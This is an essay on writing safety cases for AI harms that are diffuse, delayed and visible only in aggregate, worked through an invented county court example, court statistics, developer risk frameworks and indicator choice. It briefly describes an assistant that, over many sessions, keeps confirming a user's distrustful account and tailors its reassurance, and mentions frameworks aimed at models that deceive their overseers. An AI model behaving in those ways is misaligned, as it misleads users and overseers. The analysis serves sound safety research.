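# Building safety arguments for harms that are diffuse, delayed and only visible in aggregate

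## What a safety case is and which harms it leaves out

A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence behind each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator of a nuclear plant, an oil platform or a railway writes one to show a regulator that it knows what could go wrong and has done enough about it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Britain's offshore oil and gas industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, its railways after the King's Cross escalator fire and the Clapham crash, and its high-rise housing sector after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. With this method, regulators moved from prescribing how to build things to setting goals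 and leaving companies to show how they met them.

Each of those disasters had a date and a place, and investigators could work back from the wreckage to a cause. Since 2024, AI developers and government institutes have been adapting the method to AI systems. But some of the harms people fear from AI fall on many people in small amounts, build up over years and show only in statistics. One is institutional erosion, the gradual loss of an institution's ability to do its job. For example, courts may take longer to decide cases, or peer review may let more bad papers through. Whether anyone can write an honest safety case about institutional erosion depends on how much of the method relies on there being an accident.

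### The parts of a safety case, in one example

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the argument has to convince them otherwise.

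Habli and colleagues give a medical example small enough to follow in full. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors treat it partly with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers had used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to increase a numerical reward, to build a program that recommends doses. They then looked for ways its advice could hurt someone.

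The researchers chose abrupt changes of dose as the hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the standard definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm. A sharp cut in dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. The researchers counted a change as abrupt if consecutive doses differed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Clinicians had made such a change in 60 of 2,160 cases (about 3%), while the program would have made one in 756 of the same cases (35%).

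They looked for the cause in the training. No input told the model directly how far a dose departed from the one before, and nothing in the training objective made a jump costly. So the safeguard had two parts. The researchers added the relative change of dose to the inputs, and they added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

Here V is the recommended dose minus the previous dose, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero for a change of 0.5 and λ for a change of 1.75. After retraining, the program still exceeded the limit in 170 cases, or 8%, which is almost three times the clinicians' rate. Someone responsible for the system has to accept this remaining risk or pay for more work.

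In a safety case, the claim would be that the program recommends abrupt changes of dose acceptably rarely. A claim is a true-or-false statement that evidence is meant to support. The evidence here is the count of 170 in 2,160. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and it depends on assuming that future patients will resemble those 2,160, that 0.75 is the right threshold, and that clinicians' habits are a fair standard. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the step between them. For example, the next hospital may admit sicker patients, or the penalty may also hold back a steep dose increase that a patient in shock needs. Such doubts are useful because someone can check them, and a good reviewer spends most of the time looking for them.

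### Where the steps fail

We can put an invented case through the same steps. An AI assistant helps people draft claims for a county court. The drafts are accurate, and each one helps a person with a real grievance. The court can decide 1,000 cases a month. It used to receive 1,000 a month and now receives 1,050. After a year, 600 cases are waiting and a new claimant waits about 18 days longer than before. After three years, the extra wait is nearly eight weeks and judges have started to shorten hearings. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha would call this societal harm, which she distinguishes from harm to a person or a group.

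This harm is diffuse, with thousands of people each losing some days. The analysis fails at its first step, naming the hazard. Feakins and colleagues write that safety management always begins by describing the system and identifying hazards or hazardous events, and the usual techniques require the analyst to name one. In bow-tie analysis, which Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) describe in *Risk of What?*, the analyst writes an undesired event in the middle of a diagram, with causes and preventive barriers to the left and consequences and the measures that limit them to the right. For the court, the analyst has no event to write in the middle, because a growing queue is a trend and any date chosen as the day it became an accident would be arbitrary.

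The harm is also delayed, which removes the evidence about remaining risk. The sepsis researchers could get their 8% from existing cases, without endangering new patients. For the court, even a month-long test across the whole county, which no developer would run before release, would lengthen the wait by only a day and a half, and ordinary variation in filings would hide that. A safety case can still be possible when harm is delayed, provided there is an early event to study in its place. For example, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that an unauthorised disclosure of personal data may do its damage much later, but investigators can still examine the disclosure.

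Finally, the harm is aggregate, meaning that it is detectable only in totals or rates. This breaks the step from identifying a hazard to finding its cause and a safeguard. The sepsis figures were rates too, but anyone could pull out one of the 756 recommendations, see what was wrong with it and attach a penalty to it. Someone who reads the 50 extra court filings one by one will find no fault in any of them, so a filter against bad drafts would correctly let them all through.

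### From clean outputs to safe use

Developers do most of their safety testing on outputs. They ask a model questions, have people or other models mark the answers, and report how many were unacceptable. Li and colleagues point out that such testing can lead people to infer that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found an unacceptable response in the sample. They call this "trajectory neglect", meaning the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use.

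Their example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. In each reply, the assistant acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible reading without breaking any rule. Over many sessions, it keeps confirming the same account, learns which explanations the person accepts, and tailors its reassurance to them. A reviewer who grades each reply separately would pass them all. Longer test conversations do not fix this if the reviewer still grades only the last answer.

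The inference depends on an unstated premise, that the harm of the whole is no greater than the sum of the harms a reviewer could see in the parts. Li and colleagues give reasons to doubt it. Repetition can make an answer more credible, and details that a person shared for separate purposes can reveal a good deal when combined. The court example is plainer. The same 50 drafts would do no harm in a county whose court could decide 1,100 cases a month. The harm therefore depends on the court's capacity rather than on anything in the drafts, and marking them more carefully would not reveal it.

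Drawing on traditional safety engineering, Feakins and colleagues criticise a related habit in much recent writing on safety cases for advanced AI, which is to count a system as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at release. An airliner is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the fact that test aircraft did not crash is only part of the argument. The criticism is fair. They propose gathering evidence from the first design decisions through to decommissioning, but only the last stages of this would help the court, because careful decisions during training do not change the number of cases a judge can hear.

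Li and colleagues give three reasons why accumulated harm is hard to see. It leaves no artefact to copy and inspect. Its cause is hard to establish, since a person who grows lonelier while using an assistant may be using it because they are lonely. Finally, measuring it requires choosing an outcome, a duration and a baseline, which testing outputs does not. They add that these difficulties are not evidence that the harm is absent.

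They are not evidence that it is present either. The paper takes a position without presenting new data, and the studies it cites have mixed results. In one, using an assistant that agreed too readily for three weeks affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their dealings with other people. In a four-week randomised study of chatbot use, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes. People who used the chatbot more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so the chatbot may not be the cause. Nearly all of this evidence concerns individual users, and the paper mostly discusses effects on institutions as a possibility. The paper does establish a logical point about which conclusions an output test can support, and that point holds whatever later studies find.

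### Exclusions in writing

Developers do not always overlook such harms by accident. Often they rule them out in so many words.

The clearest case is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), which the company uses to decide which dangers to measure before it releases a model. A danger becomes a "Tracked Category" only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm. Capability evaluations must be able to closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It must be net new, meaning not possible with the tools of about 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable".

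As OpenAI explains that last criterion, an outcome meets it either if people feel its severe harms immediately or if those harms become inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A slow harm that nobody could undo would therefore meet it. The queue at the county court would not, because it grows slowly and the government could in principle clear it by hiring judges. The queue would probably fail the severity criterion as well, because long waits for judgment kill few people directly and their cost is hard to add up. It would also fail the measurement criterion, because no test of a model's capabilities measures the state of a court.

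The criteria immediately led OpenAI to stop counting persuasion when deciding whether to release a model. The company had been evaluating how well its models persuade people, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached "medium" risk. OpenAI said it dropped persuasion from the new version because many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and do not fit the definition of severe harm. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations, but these are rules of use and enforcement after release.

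Later documents changed this only in part. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, including California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The policy lists harmful manipulation as a key risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A risk related to persuasion therefore returned because of the law, but the company still described the older framework as the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to revise the older framework. The stated purpose was to connect the company's monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment, and slow social harm was not among the reasons given. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to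 Astra* still judged the company's newest model against the existing thresholds.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* draws a similar boundary. It sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but covers only the first two. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single party at fault. Habli and colleagues describe the second version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework as almost exclusively about misuse and models that deceive their overseers.

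Even researchers who define catastrophe broadly tend to narrow it when they write down an objective. Buhl and colleagues count significant disruption to "the social and political order" among catastrophic risks. Under their sample objective, which they offer only as a sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The objective leaves out the disruption and covers only events with a death toll, most likely because researchers can attach a probability to such events.

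### The case for leaving these harms out

The exclusion can be deliberate. Fearnley and colleagues at the University of York, several of whom specialise in safety assurance, want their field to look beyond physical injury. But they exclude what they call systemic harms, such as discrimination built into institutions or the erosion of democratic norms, and they give two reasons for doing so.

Safety engineers identify a risk, analyse it and judge whether it is acceptable. Fearnley and colleagues think this method fails at all three steps for systemic harms, which are widespread, indirect and slow, and depend on political decisions, culture and economic structure as much as on any product. In the county court, a finance ministry that cuts the number of judges could do more damage in a week than the assistant does in a year. An engineer who signed a statement about the length of the queue would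 therefore be vouching for the ministry's decisions.

The other reason is overload, since a discipline that has to prevent every bad outcome has no special competence in preventing any of them. Fearnley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who said after the international AI safety summit of 2023 that its declaration had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They also quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and look after laid-off workers.

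The record of safety cases in industries that already use them strengthens the objection. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking and that industries adopt it largely because it looks sensible. They also cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, after which a review highlighted how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. This can happen more easily with a court system than with an aircraft, because a crash eventually exposes a wrong argument about an aircraft, while a wrong argument about a court system may never be exposed. A document that certified a product as harmless to democracy, and that no observation could refute, would be worse than no document, because its owner could use it to answer critics.

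Fearnley and colleagues would therefore add only psychological harm. They define it broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress, and leave the question of how much is acceptable to the risk assessment. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 already defines harm as "physical or psychological", and psychologists have instruments for measuring psychological harm. It also fits the bow-tie diagram. Theirs has abusive output from a chatbot in the middle, poor monitoring among the causes, adversarial testing as a barrier and limits on use as a way to contain the damage.

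That works well for an abusive message, which is an event, but less well for some of Fearnley and colleagues' other examples. They discuss Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. An earlier study warned that if Dora took all the easy cases, clinicians would see only the hard ones and might burn out sooner. This harm could occur without any call going wrong, because it comes from the mix of work left to clinicians. It would appear, if at all, months later in sickness and resignation figures. They also cite research suggesting that more time on social media may partly explain a rise in suicidal behaviour among adolescents. That claim is also about rates, and the cause is disputed. They place both harms inside the boundary, yet both are delayed and show up mainly in totals. Classing a harm as psychological rather than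 systemic therefore doesn't establish that present methods can handle it.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which shares three authors with *Risk of What?*, takes a wider view of what belongs in a safety case. Its top level is an ethical argument based on four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect autonomy and be just. Arguments about the whole system come one level down, and arguments about the AI models inside it come below those. The main claim in the justice part is that benefits, tolerable remaining risk and tolerable limits on autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. One supporting claim is that deployment does not entrench existing inequalities.

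The last claim concerns an aggregate harm, and it appears in a safety case from a group that includes sceptics of systemic harm. The two positions are compatible, since Fearnley and colleagues treat safety as one part of ethics and leave social harm to the other parts. But the BIG argument gives very little guidance on how to support such a claim. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements are scarce, and their fullest examples with numbers come from engineering. One of these examples does limit an aggregate rate against a baseline. For a satellite that detects wildfires, they report a requirement that false alarms stay at or below the rate of the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Even here, a fire crew can confirm each false alarm individually by going to the site.

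Outside safety engineering, regulators routinely judge harms that are visible only in aggregate. An air-quality authority limits fine particles in city air although it cannot name one resident whom they killed, and a drug regulator can act on a small rise in heart attacks among patients many of whom would have had one anyway. Fearnley and colleagues note that safety assessment has already widened once, to include environmental damage, and that engineers managed this by working with outside specialists. That precedent is limited because much environmental damage is physical, and some of it, such as an oil spill, can be dated. It also doesn't resolve the finance ministry example, because a developer can answer for what its product adds to the queue but hardly for the whole queue. Regulators also rely on disease registers, comparison groups and legal limits on totals, which are not part of a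 standard hazard analysis. Their results can serve as evidence in a safety case, but only if its author has first stated a claim that such results could refute.

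## Defining the harm and choosing what to measure

No evidence could refute the claim "AI weakens the courts", because it doesn't specify which courts, what they have become worse at, or since when. An author can make such a claim refutable in four steps. The first is to name the interest to protect, here people's interest in having courts that settle disputes properly. The second is to split that interest into functions, meaning the separate jobs the institution does. The third is to choose at least one indicator for each function, meaning a measured quantity that stands in for it. The fourth is to set the boundaries of the measurement in time, place and population.

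It is important to define the harm before choosing what to measure. Courts publish plenty of figures on filings, and an author who starts from those will probably end up with a claim about filings, regardless of what people wanted from the courts.

### Harm to a person, a group and a society

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) defines harm as the wrongful setback of an interest and sorts harms by whose interest is set back. One of its examples is a biased facial recognition system that leads to discrimination against people of colour. If the police wrongly stop a man because of it, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across the affected group. Societal harm is damage to the interest that everyone, including people the system never scans, has in living in a society that treats its members equally.

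In the county court with the growing queue, a claimant who waits 18 days longer suffers individual harm, and the extra days of all the claimants add up to the collective harm. The societal harm also reaches a shopkeeper who has never sued anyone but whose customers pay their bills partly because they know the shopkeeper could sue. Smuha similarly writes that people who never enter a courtroom share an interest in the integrity of the justice system.

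She holds that societal harm is more than the sum of individual harms. A sceptic could reply that the shopkeeper's loss is just another individual harm, and that a long enough list of individuals would cover all the harm. The dispute matters less for a safety case than it seems, because either way its author has to count people who never used the product and never went near the court.

Such people rarely complain, and Smuha gives three reasons why a legal system that relies on individual complaints will miss the harm. The first is the knowledge gap problem, in which people may not notice a harm or, if they do, struggle to prove it or trace its cause. The second is the threshold problem, in which the harm to each person is too small to justify the cost of a legal challenge. The third is the egocentrism problem, in which people consent to a practice because it benefits them, although it harms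 others. All three apply to the county court, where a claimant cannot tell that AI-drafted claims lengthened the queue, would not sue over an 18-day delay, and may have used the assistant too.

Smuha argues from examples and does not estimate how many harms go unreported, but her reasons are enough to show that a lack of complaints is very weak evidence for this kind of safety claim.

### Starting from the thing people value

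Smuha takes environmental law as her model because pollution can also do harm that is slight for each person and slow to appear. Environmental assessors begin by listing what they want to protect, which they call valued components. *Refining Environmental Impact Assessments*, a conference paper, defines these as properties of the environment that society considers important. They can be social or cultural as well as physical. The paper traces the idea to work by Beanlands and Duinker in 1983.

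Suppose a company wants to build a sawmill on a salmon river. An assessor could list the mill's discharges and compare each with a limit. An assessor who starts from the salmon instead will count the adults that return to spawn, and must also consider the dam upstream and the farms that draw water in summer. According to the International Association for Impact Assessment's *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management*, this second approach entered American regulations in 1979, when they recognised that harm can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over time".

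The same change of starting point helps with AI. A developer who starts with the county court instead of the drafting assistant will soon see that the number of cases a judge can hear matters.

### Drawing the boundaries

Scoping means choosing what to include in an assessment, and an assessor who scopes too narrowly can miss a serious harm while reporting every figure honestly. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment's *Dealing with Scale* distinguishes the scale at which people observe something from the scale at which it happens. Observation has an extent (the total area or period covered), a resolution (the interval between observations) and a grain (the area or duration of each one). An extent of one month is too short to show the county court's slowly growing queue, and a national average is too coarse a grain. If one court in a hundred of equal size adds 100 days to its wait and the others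 do not change, the average rises by one day.

Recent cases can also distort measures of duration. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), a study of more than 4.5 million civil cases in American federal courts, illustrates this with two equally common kinds of case, one lasting 6 months and the other 18. Old cases average 12 months. Among cases filed in the past year, only the short ones have finished, so the finished cases average 6 months and the court seems to have doubled its speed. To avoid this, Shah and Levy choose a window, such as 180 days, keep only the cases filed at least that long ago, and calculate the share that finished within it.

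The federal courts have some of the best data, but state and local courts handle over 90% of American civil litigation. Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect in state and local courts because fees are lower and the rules simpler, though they did not measure it. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has since examined four state courts. It reports that signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California. However, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings, so the choice of method can greatly change the estimate.

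The choice of population can exclude the people with the most to lose. The Stanford figure leaves out debt collection, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED noted in *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Many people sued for debt never respond, and the court then enters a default judgment for the creditor. Shah and Levy leave out prisoners' cases, and so does Cohen-Sasson (2026) in *The New Pro Se*, a study of about 2.8 million federal filings. These exclusions suit the researchers' questions, but a developer who used their figures to support a claim about "the courts" would be including debtors and prisoners in that claim without evidence about them.

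### Four functions of a court

Smuha concedes that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but notes that it can be broken into more concrete elements, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. For a court, it is reasonable to start by measuring four functions.

| Function | Possible indicator | Easier measure that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timely decisions | Share of cases decided within 180 days of filing | Number of filings or documents |
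| Accurate records | Share of sampled judgments that rest on a false or misused authority | Number of decisions in which a judge mentions a fabricated citation |
| Ability to contest a decision | Share of wrong judgments that the court corrects before anyone enforces them | Number of claims or appeals |
| Public trust | Share of recent court users who found the process fair | General surveys of confidence in the courts |

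The measures in the last column mostly count activity, which can rise or fall without any change in how well the court does its job. In the federal data on **timely decisions**, an author could report a crisis or no change, depending on whether they measured docket entries (records of steps such as motions, orders or hearing dates) or the duration of cases. Shah and Levy found that the share of cases in which someone had no lawyer rose from a long-run average of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. By mid-2025, these cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI tools arrived. Yet the share of cases finished within 180 days stayed within its pre-pandemic range.

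Case duration reflects what people want from a court more closely than docket entries do. But a stable duration doesn't prove that the court is working well, because judges may have kept pace by giving each document less attention, which would make their decisions less accurate. The court's functions therefore need to be measured together. Docket entries are still worth watching as a sign of pressure on judges.

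For **accurate records**, the best-known figures come from legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026, it held 1,398. An analysis in Law360 Canada found 7 Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026.

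Fabricated citations have clearly become a common nuisance. But these counts cover fabrications that judges noticed and wrote about, so in most of the cases the court caught the error. The entries in which the error got into a ruling are more worrying. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award that relied on non-existent authorities. In May, Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI.

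An audit would measure accuracy more directly, by checking every authority cited in a random sample of judgments. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five kinds of error to look for. Two of them, cases that do not exist and references that lead to a different case, can be found with only a database lookup. The auditor would need the text of the cited opinion to find the other three, which are wrong page numbers, inexact quotations and real cases cited for something they do not support.

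In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had granted default judgment. They found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 32% had errors that should have been corrected before judgment. In a sample this small, that result is consistent with a true rate of major defects between about 2% and 8%, so an audit of this size would not detect a rise from 4% to 5%. The audit does show that a court can have a substantial error rate for reasons unrelated to AI-drafted claims. Anyone writing a safety argument who assumed that the court made no errors before AI would blame AI for errors that already existed.

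The **ability to contest a decision** is different from the ability to file a document. Cohen-Sasson separates access to drafting from access to a remedy, and judging by his data, people seem to have gained more of the first. He scored complaints by people without lawyers for features typical of AI writing. The flagged complaints cited more law than the others, but among finished cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest. He found no significant difference in how often the two groups of plaintiffs won. The score is only a proxy for AI use, and many recent cases are still pending. He adds that filing has value even when a judge dismisses the claim, because the person has at least reached a court, and that more filings at a steady success rate would mean more successes in total.

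A better indicator would measure how often errors are corrected in time. If auditors find that 4% of default judgments should never have been entered, they can check how many of those debtors got the judgment set aside before the creditor took money from their wages.

**Public trust** is the hardest of the four to measure. Confidence in the courts might fall in a national survey because of a bitter dispute over one supreme court appointment, even among people in counties where nothing had changed. Surveys of people who have just used a particular court are less affected by national politics, and comparing the results with trust in another local institution can remove some of the remaining drift. Trust still needs to be read alongside other measures. People may trust a court because nobody has discovered its mistakes, so a developer should not count rising trust as good news while the audited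 error rate is also rising.

### Gamed targets and misleading averages

Once a product's place on the market depends on an indicator, people will try to improve the indicator, whether or not that reduces the harm. A developer judged by the number of non-existent cases in its users' filings could add a database lookup and bring that number close to zero. The filings would still cite real cases for things they do not support, and those errors are harder for a judge to spot. A court judged on its speed could dismiss more claims on technical grounds.

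Adding a second indicator that would get worse if the first were gamed gives some protection. For example, if a court is measured on speed, hasty dismissals improve that figure but should raise the share of decisions that a higher court overturns. It also helps if outsiders draw the audit sample and the developer does not know in advance which kinds of error they will look for.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group, even when nobody cheats. Suppose 900 claimants with lawyers and 100 without all wait 30 days for a hearing. The court then gives priority to cases with lawyers because they are easier to handle, and the wait for the other 100 rises to 120 days. The overall average rises from 30 days to 39, which looks tolerable, and the median stays at 30, but one claimant in ten now waits four times as long.

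The federal figures also vary widely by type of case. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by 5.6 percentage points overall after the release of ChatGPT, but it rose by 7.4 points in civil rights cases and fell by 3.7 points in immigration cases. Anyone writing a safety argument should decide which groups to report separately before seeing the data, and should choose those with the most to lose. Otherwise they may be tempted to search through dozens of subgroups for an alarming one, or to stop looking when the total seems fine.

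### Whether the institution can still correct errors

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) propose a criterion that applies across these functions. They argue that, before counting faster work as progress, safety reviewers should ask whether an AI system improves or degrades an institution's capacity to correct errors. They reason that institutions stay safe by catching mistakes and recovering from them, so a system that makes mistakes harder to catch can turn a modest error rate into a serious one.

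The number of errors caught can fall while the number missed rises. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 false citations reach a court in a year and its staff catch 90, so that 10 end up in judgments. AI tools then double the number of false citations to 200, and the busier staff catch only 40% of them. A database of flagged citations would show a slight improvement, from 90 to 80, even though the number that end up in judgments rises from 10 to 120.

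Kasneci and Kasneci suggest indicators such as the time it takes to detect an error and recover from it, and the fraction of seriously wrong outputs that people correct before anyone acts on them. Some of their other indicators are ambiguous. A rise in reported near misses can mean more errors or more honest reporting. They acknowledge that if human reviewers approve nearly everything an AI system produces, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking properly. Their best answer to this is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. A court could test its staff with false citations planted in copies of closed files, but it should not plant them in live cases.

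The paper is a perspective piece with no new measurements, and the criterion does not cover every harm. For example, the queue in the county court example grew even though the drafts contained no errors. Delay does weaken correction indirectly, because a successful appeal does little for a tenant who has already been evicted. The criterion can also favour AI. Worledge and colleagues found that an AI assistant for reviewing default judgments cut people's errors by up to 62% on the legal requirements that involved searching through many documents.

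### Who decides which interests count

Two readers can accept the same figures and disagree about whether they describe a harm. Shah and Levy treat the rise in cases without lawyers as a growing burden on the courts. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that this blames people for using the one source of help they can afford, and points out that companies also use AI to file debt claims in bulk. The response also disputes the cause of the rise, but even perfect data on the cause would not settle whether a claim that someone could not have brought in 2021 is a gain in access or a burden on judges.

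Judges already face this trade-off. In October 2026, Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). The following month, a Florida appeal court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from submitting his own filings in his case after he allegedly flooded the trial court with documents, many written with AI (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). If courts used this remedy more widely, though, they would shorten the queue by shutting people out, and the figure for timely decisions would improve.

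A statistician can work out how precisely an audit measures errors, but has no special authority to say how many days of delay are acceptable so that one more person can be heard. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) lists how to define harms, how to rank them and whether to include affected people among the decisions that organisations make when they govern AI. It argues that such decisions reflect the institutions people work in and are not neutral. A company used to thinking about productivity may well choose speed as its indicator, while a bar association may choose accuracy.

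Existing lists of risks help only with the first step. The European Union's AI Act names public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "society as a whole" among the interests that systemic risks threaten. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers and found 13 categories of risk, including the erosion of democratic processes and of trust in institutions. It lists them alphabetically because their relative importance may vary with time and context. An author can use such a list to check for forgotten interests, but not to decide whether a fast court matters more than an open one.

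A public body that answers to the people affected, such as a legislature or the authority that runs the courts, should therefore set the ranking after a public consultation. The developer can propose indicators and supply data, but it has an interest in choosing measures that its product will pass. Judges should advise but not have the only say, since they have an interest in a lighter workload. Smuha describes a suitable procedure, taken from environmental law. A public authority considering an AI system would publish an assessment of the system's effects on democracy and the rule of law, anyone with an interest could comment without first proving personal harm, and the authority would have to give reasons for its decision. She designed this mainly for systems that governments buy. A drafting assistant that people use at home reaches the courts without any such decision, so someone would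 have to start the consultation on the courts' behalf, preferably before the figures come in and each side knows which indicator suits it.

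## Choosing the claim and the level of harm that would refute it

Suppose the developer of the county court assistant has agreed to report how many cases the court decides within 180 days and how many judgments rest on false authorities. Someone still has to decide how much worse those figures can get before the assistant counts as unsafe.

Saying that there is no evidence of harm does not replace choosing the level of harm that would refute a safety claim. The statement is true of any product nobody has studied, and a developer can keep it true by studying the product badly. For example, in *Introductory Remarks*, Chong (2018) and other officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported that 9 of 1,564 patients taking the diabetes drug sitagliptin in its main early trials had a serious heart disorder, as did 3 of 778 patients in the comparison groups. Nobody would call that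 evidence of harm, but by the usual calculation, the counts are compatible with anything from a 60% fall in the rate to a fivefold rise.

The trials of that period were also poorly suited to detecting heart problems. Drug makers often excluded patients who had recently had a heart attack, few patients took the drug for more than a year, and investigators reported heart problems according to their own judgment. A later trial of sitagliptin in more than 14,000 patients found no sign of extra heart attacks, but the early data could not have shown that.

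### Four claims that evidence can refute

A claim about an aggregate harm needs a level of harm that would prove it wrong. At least four kinds of claim have one.

| Claim | What would refute it | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Margin: the product adds less than a stated amount of harm | A comparison in which even the lowest plausible increase exceeds that amount | Researchers can compare exposed and unexposed groups, and the harm is common enough to count |
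| Shared limit: the product's contribution fits within a total that all contributors share | A total above the limit, or a contribution larger than the product's share | The damage depends on a total load, and many parties add to it |
| Recovery: people would detect the harm and reverse it in time | A drill or real case in which detection, withdrawal and repair take too long | Nobody can measure the harm before release, but it builds slowly and people can undo it |
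| Replacement: the product is no worse than what it replaces | More harm than before on the same indicator, or proof that the old arrangement was itself unacceptable | The product really displaces something whose record people know and accept |

Before seeing the data, people agree on a margin, which is the largest increase in harm they will accept. If the margin is 5%, the developer of the court assistant might claim that the assistant lengthens the average wait by less than 5%. Data compatible with increases of both 2% and 8% would neither support nor refute that claim.

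Margin claims can mislead when several products add to the same load. If the court could decide 1,100 cases a month and received 1,000, it would have room for 100 more. Three assistants that added 50, 40 and 30 cases a month would each stay within a 5% margin on filings, but together they would add 120 and create a backlog. A shared limit would catch this, although someone would have to divide the spare capacity among the products.

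A claim that a harm is recoverable has to cover repairing the damage as well as withdrawing the product. In the original example, the assistant adds 50 cases a month to a court that already receives 1,000, the most it can handle. If staff take four months to notice and the developer takes one more to withdraw the product, 250 cases will be waiting. Filings then return to 1,000 a month, so the backlog stays at 250 until someone pays for extra hearings. An author who calls this harm reversible should be able to say who will pay for them.

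Replacement claims are attractive because they don't require agreement on how much harm is tolerable in the abstract. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, includes one. It lets a provider skip some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the provider must know of no other reason to think the risk has materially grown. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the skipped work.

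A claim that a product is no worse than what came before can miss aggregate harm, because the product may add to what people did before instead of replacing it. If 1,000 handwritten filings contained 50 with serious errors and 1,500 AI-drafted ones contain 60, the error rate has fallen from 5% to 4%, but the judge has ten more bad filings to deal with. Small declines can also accumulate. After ten successive versions that are each 2% worse than the last, the product is 22% worse than the original, so every version should be compared with the same fixed reference.

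### The alarm over rosiglitazone

Regulators tested the margin claim on a large scale with diabetes drugs. People with type 2 diabetes are two to four times as likely as others to die of cardiovascular disease, so when one has a heart attack, doctors cannot tell whether a drug caused it.

The FDA approved these drugs because they lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over two or three months. Trials had linked lower HbA1c to less damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys, but HbA1c was not a useful guide to heart attacks. There had been reason to worry since 1970, when a trial found that patients on diet plus the drug tolbutamide died of cardiovascular causes at about two and a half times the rate of patients on diet alone.

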